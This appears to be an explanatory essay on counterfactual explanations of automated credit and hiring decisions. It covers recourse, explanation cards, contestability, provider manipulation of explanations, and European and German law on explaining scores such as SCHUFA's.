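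Either the lender or the applicant has to bear the risk that the model changes while the applicant is saving up or studying. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a person who makes the changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would protect applicants, but a lender that had recommended changes that raise an applicant's score without making repayment more likely would have to approve people it expected to default. A promise with an expiry date would limit the lender's risk and still let people plan.

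### What readers assume

Even if the model stays fixed, people seldom end up exactly at the contrasting case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, who learns that a balance of $14,000 would have secured a loan. If she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, she is likely to make three assumptions.

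- Going further also works. A balance of $16,000 should be at least as good as $14,000.
- Small changes elsewhere do no harm. She will be 34 by the time she reapplies, and expects this not to matter.
- Similar people get the same advice. A colleague of about her age, with a similar income and balance, should also need about $10,000 more.

None of these three assumptions follows from the explanation, which describes the classifier's output for one input. For instance, a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who stays too long gets refused. Günther and colleagues plot the boundary of a random forest that predicts income, and all three assumptions fail around one of the contrasting cases. The person who receives the explanation can't tell whether the model behaves this way.

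Members of the same team showed in 2025 that a bare counterfactual establishes little if the model could be arbitrarily complex. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might do with other cases. To measure this, they consider random cases labelled by coin toss and compare how well two sets of functions can match those labels. The first set contains all functions consistent with the original prediction, and the second contains only those also consistent with the explanation. If the second set can match the labels just as well, the explanation has ruled out nothing useful.

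A single contrasting case is uninformative when the model could be any continuous function. However many other cases we draw, and whatever values we assign them, some continuous function matches those values and still gives the required answer at the contrasting case. Knowing that higher values of one feature also work, with the other features fixed, doesn't help, because random cases almost never fall exactly on the line those values form. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if it comes with either a region around the contrasting case where every case gets the new class, or a region around the original where every case is refused and the same change works for all of them.

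Real classifiers are not arbitrary functions, and someone who knows that a lender uses a simple weighted sum can infer a good deal from one contrasting case. The theorem also does not invalidate the test of whether a term in a rule matters. If two cases differ only in that term and receive different decisions, the term matters, however complicated the model is elsewhere.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also provide a card stating which conclusions are safe to draw from it. Their example uses a decision tree trained on South German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM).

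| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Advice | Open a savings account and save 100 DM. |
| Where the advice holds | Savings may go above 100 DM, but the applicant must not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference. |
| Warning | Changes in other features, such as job or number of dependants, may alter the decision. |
| Similar people | Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 DM get the same refusal and the same advice. |

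The card is easy to compute for a decision tree. The program DiCE finds a contrasting case, and the conditions on the path to that case's leaf define a region in which the tree approves everyone. For the last row, the program shifts this region back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's leaf. The tree refuses everyone in this overlap now and would approve them after the same change.

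A region can be too small for anyone to reach in practice. The counterfactual would still be informative in the mathematical sense, but the card would show the applicant how little room there is. Cards can also expose odd behaviour. In a second example, a model predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week, and the advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The card guarantees the result only for education up to a master's degree, so the guarantee doesn't cover a doctorate.

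The region on a card is in effect a sufficient rule for approval, and its terms include the features the applicant should hold steady. The conjunctive counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues serve the same purpose, but their method removes redundant terms, while a path through a tree can contain conditions that make no difference. If a card requires having no checking account, for example, another leaf might approve applicants who have one and meet the other conditions. To check whether the requirement matters, the provider would have to look for a witness, meaning an applicant who has a checking account, meets all the other conditions and is refused. If there is no witness, the card could stop someone from opening an account for no reason.

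Günther and colleagues leave user tests to future work. Those tests could usefully check whether people take "remains valid as long as" to mean that the lender will refuse them otherwise, which the card does not establish.

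## Whether a contrasting case helps a person challenge a decision

An applicant who believes that a refusal was a mistake wants the lender to withdraw it, and has little use for advice on how to qualify next year. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, which may still confirm the decision.

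Recourse assumes some cooperation, because the applicant accepts the refusal and trusts the lender's advice. Someone who contests a refusal is the lender's opponent, and the lender may lose trust or face a legal claim if the error comes out. Advice also has to name features the applicant can change, such as debt, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns features they can't easily change, such as race or age. The same contrasting case will therefore seldom serve for both recourse and a challenge.

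### Which errors a contrasting case can reveal

Counterfactual explanations help most in cases of discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" shows that the decision depended on race while everything else stayed the same, and Huang and Grote think this alone may justify a demand for review. The counterfactual doesn't have to describe the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In one of their examples, an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have got the job either with another year of experience or if he had been white. A program that looks for the nearest case might report only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race as well.

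For some features, a person needs more than a counterfactual to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his condition caused the poor result and had little bearing on the work. Behm had job reports to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

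Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. The minimal change set then contains both features, so checking each one separately would miss the discrimination. With n yes-or-no features that the model shouldn't use, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, or 3 for two features and 31 for five.

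A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, but wouldn't have if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him by identifying the pattern that doesn't apply to him, but only if the program happens to choose diet from all the features it could have changed, and he knows enough medicine to see why that matters.

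Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. If the explanation gives the ratio she needed, she will notice that hers is already lower. If it names some other feature, she learns nothing about the mistake. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm the entries. A table explaining the decision would partly serve this purpose if it listed the recorded value of every feature, including the unchanged ones.

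### How a provider can influence the answer

A refusal usually has many true counterfactual explanations, so whoever provides them can choose which ones the applicant sees. Huang and Grote use Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term "explanation hacking" for choosing the ones that suit the provider. Kenji's employer could tell him about the year of experience and leave out race. Running the altered case through the model would not expose this, because the explanation is true. The employer wouldn't have to pick explanations by hand, because a distance measure that treats a change of race as very large would keep race out of the nearest case.

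Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose requiring the explanation that best helps the person understand why the model made its decision. Huang and Grote object that this is too narrow for someone who wants to contest a decision. They think a person should be able to challenge a rejection if changing only the person's race would have reversed it, even if race was not the main reason.

A provider could also train the model itself to mislead, as Slack, Hilgard, Lakkaraju and Singh showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). For the models they trained, a standard search found changes of similar difficulty for different groups, so an auditor who compared the groups would see equal treatment. When they slightly altered the records of a favoured group, the same search found changes up to 20 times easier. The method exploits searches that stop at a local minimum, so an exact search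 should be much harder to fool in this way.

### Cases that the applicant chooses

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own contrasting cases on the model. Behm could ask what would have happened if he had scored better on the test or been of another race. Without this option, he might be told only that a doctorate would have got him the job, which could be true but would give him nothing to contest.

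Such queries would also let an applicant test the reason a lender gives. Suppose the first lender refuses an applicant whose record shows a steady income, high debt and no guarantor, and gives the lack of a guarantor as its only reason. The applicant resubmits the record with only the debt changed, from high to low, and the model approves it. The approval shows that lacking a guarantor is not enough for a refusal, so the lender's full reason must have included the high debt.

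A query that fails to change the decision is harder to interpret, because some other combination of the features outside the rule might still change it. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. A limited number of queries can therefore prove that a term matters or that a stated reason is incomplete, but will rarely prove that a term is redundant. The provider can prove redundancy more easily because it can run a solver on the model.

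The limit on queries exists because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. People who understand a model can also game it, and Huang and Grote warn that this tends to favour those who are already privileged. An applicant with few queries could test the most plausible suspicions first or spread the queries over different kinds of features.

Many applicants wouldn't know what to ask. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote suggest publishing a summary of the features a model relies on most, and having case workers who know law and statistics help applicants choose their queries. They don't say how much of this expense is reasonable. Their argument for the scheme is philosophical, and they don't test how often applicants would find anything.

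### Evidence that the decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that an explanation can expose an error in the model without showing that the decision was wrong. They call a decision epistemically correct if it follows from the decision-maker's chosen threshold and the true probability of the outcome given the person's features. For example, a lender might aim to approve everyone whose true chance of repaying is over 50%. It doesn't know the true chances, so it uses a model to estimate them.

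A contrasting case can reveal that a model is faulty even when the decision a person received was correct. In one example, a single feature, x, runs from 0 to 1 and equals an applicant's true chance of repaying a loan, so the lender should approve applicants above 0.5. Its faulty model approves only those between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns that 0.26 would have been enough. The two cases are so similar that they should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them. Its mistake is approving the case at 0.26, which should also be refused because it falls below 0.5.

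The model also refuses an applicant at 0.8, who learns that 0.74 would have been enough. This time the refusal is a mistake, but the explanation again shows only that the model treats two similar cases differently, not which decision is wrong. Sometimes neither decision is wrong. A lender can reasonably approve an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old with the same finances, because only one of them is legally an adult.

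Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar conclusions about LIME and Anchors. They consider only challenges to mistaken predictions and set aside ethical grounds. A counterfactual that changes only race can support a complaint of discrimination whether or not the person would have repaid the loan. The two papers are compatible because a contrasting case can show that a decision rested on something it shouldn't have, even though it usually can't show that the prediction was wrong.

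Freiesleben and colleagues want people who challenge a decision to have access to evidence besides contrasting cases, such as disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so a lender could have ended up with a different model of about the same accuracy. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. If approval is correct, 70 of the models are wrong about this applicant, and if refusal is correct, 30 are, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

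The disagreement shows that the result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a review. But like a counterfactual, it doesn't show whether this decision was an error. If refusal is the correct answer, the 30 models that approve are wrong, so their disagreement does not mean that the refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

Proof that a record is incorrect is more conclusive. If the applicant can prove the true values, and the model gives a different decision for them, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. The corrected record is the contrasting case the applicant needs. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and query the model with other values.

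The last kind of evidence is facts that the model never considered. A student flagged for cheating by a program could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and Yaojun could produce his diagnosis. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average with extra information than without it. But real decision-makers seldom have a model that can take in whatever a person submits, so someone has to judge how much the new evidence should count.

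### What people can demand under European law

When the GDPR permits a decision based solely on automated processing, the person affected can generally demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that a credit score can count as a decision if the business receiving it relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

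The same court considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It remarked that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

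The remark describes counterfactuals as only one possible way to comply. It doesn't specify who chooses the different data. If the company chooses, it could pick a true counterfactual that gives the customer no grounds for a challenge.

Courts have often asked for information about weights instead. In 2023, according to Górski, the Amsterdam court of appeal required only the weights that apply across all cases. These may not explain an individual refusal, since a model can give income half the weight and still refuse one applicant because of their credit history. In April 2025, a German regional court required an explanation of which data affected a score, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025). But Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, observed that most German civil courts had carried on as before despite the EU judgments.

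SCHUFA won four appeals at Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 21 October 2026, and according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. However, Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that under the written reasons, if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. The judges also questioned whether this right to an explanation covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

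The rulings make it easier to prove that a score was decisive. Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that if a business refuses a contract shortly after receiving a score, the courts will presume that the score was the cause. Previously, a customer might have needed evidence from inside the bank. Hubrig objects that people get the detailed explanation only after a disadvantage, such as losing a loan or a flat, so they can't use it to find errors beforehand.

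How useful the explanation will be depends on its detail. If the lender that scores applicants on income and debt disclosed its exact formula, a refused applicant could work out how much less debt would have been enough. The applicant could not construct a contrasting case if the lender disclosed only that debt was a high risk and counted for more than income. The four cases concern information that SCHUFA gave in 2023 about a scoring model it has been replacing since spring 2026. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026.

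Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems in November 2025, so that date may have changed.

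Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski argues that loan applicants must therefore rely on the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles them to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The directive applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so an applicant doesn't have to show that a score was decisive.

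Górski also thinks technical explanations, including counterfactuals, are not enough. A judge who relies on an expert's report must still give reasons for the judgment, and Górski wants lenders to justify refusals in a similar way, with the facts, the rules that apply to them and an argument connecting the two. An applicant could dispute the facts in such a justification directly, but would still need to query the model to find out whether it had followed the stated rule.
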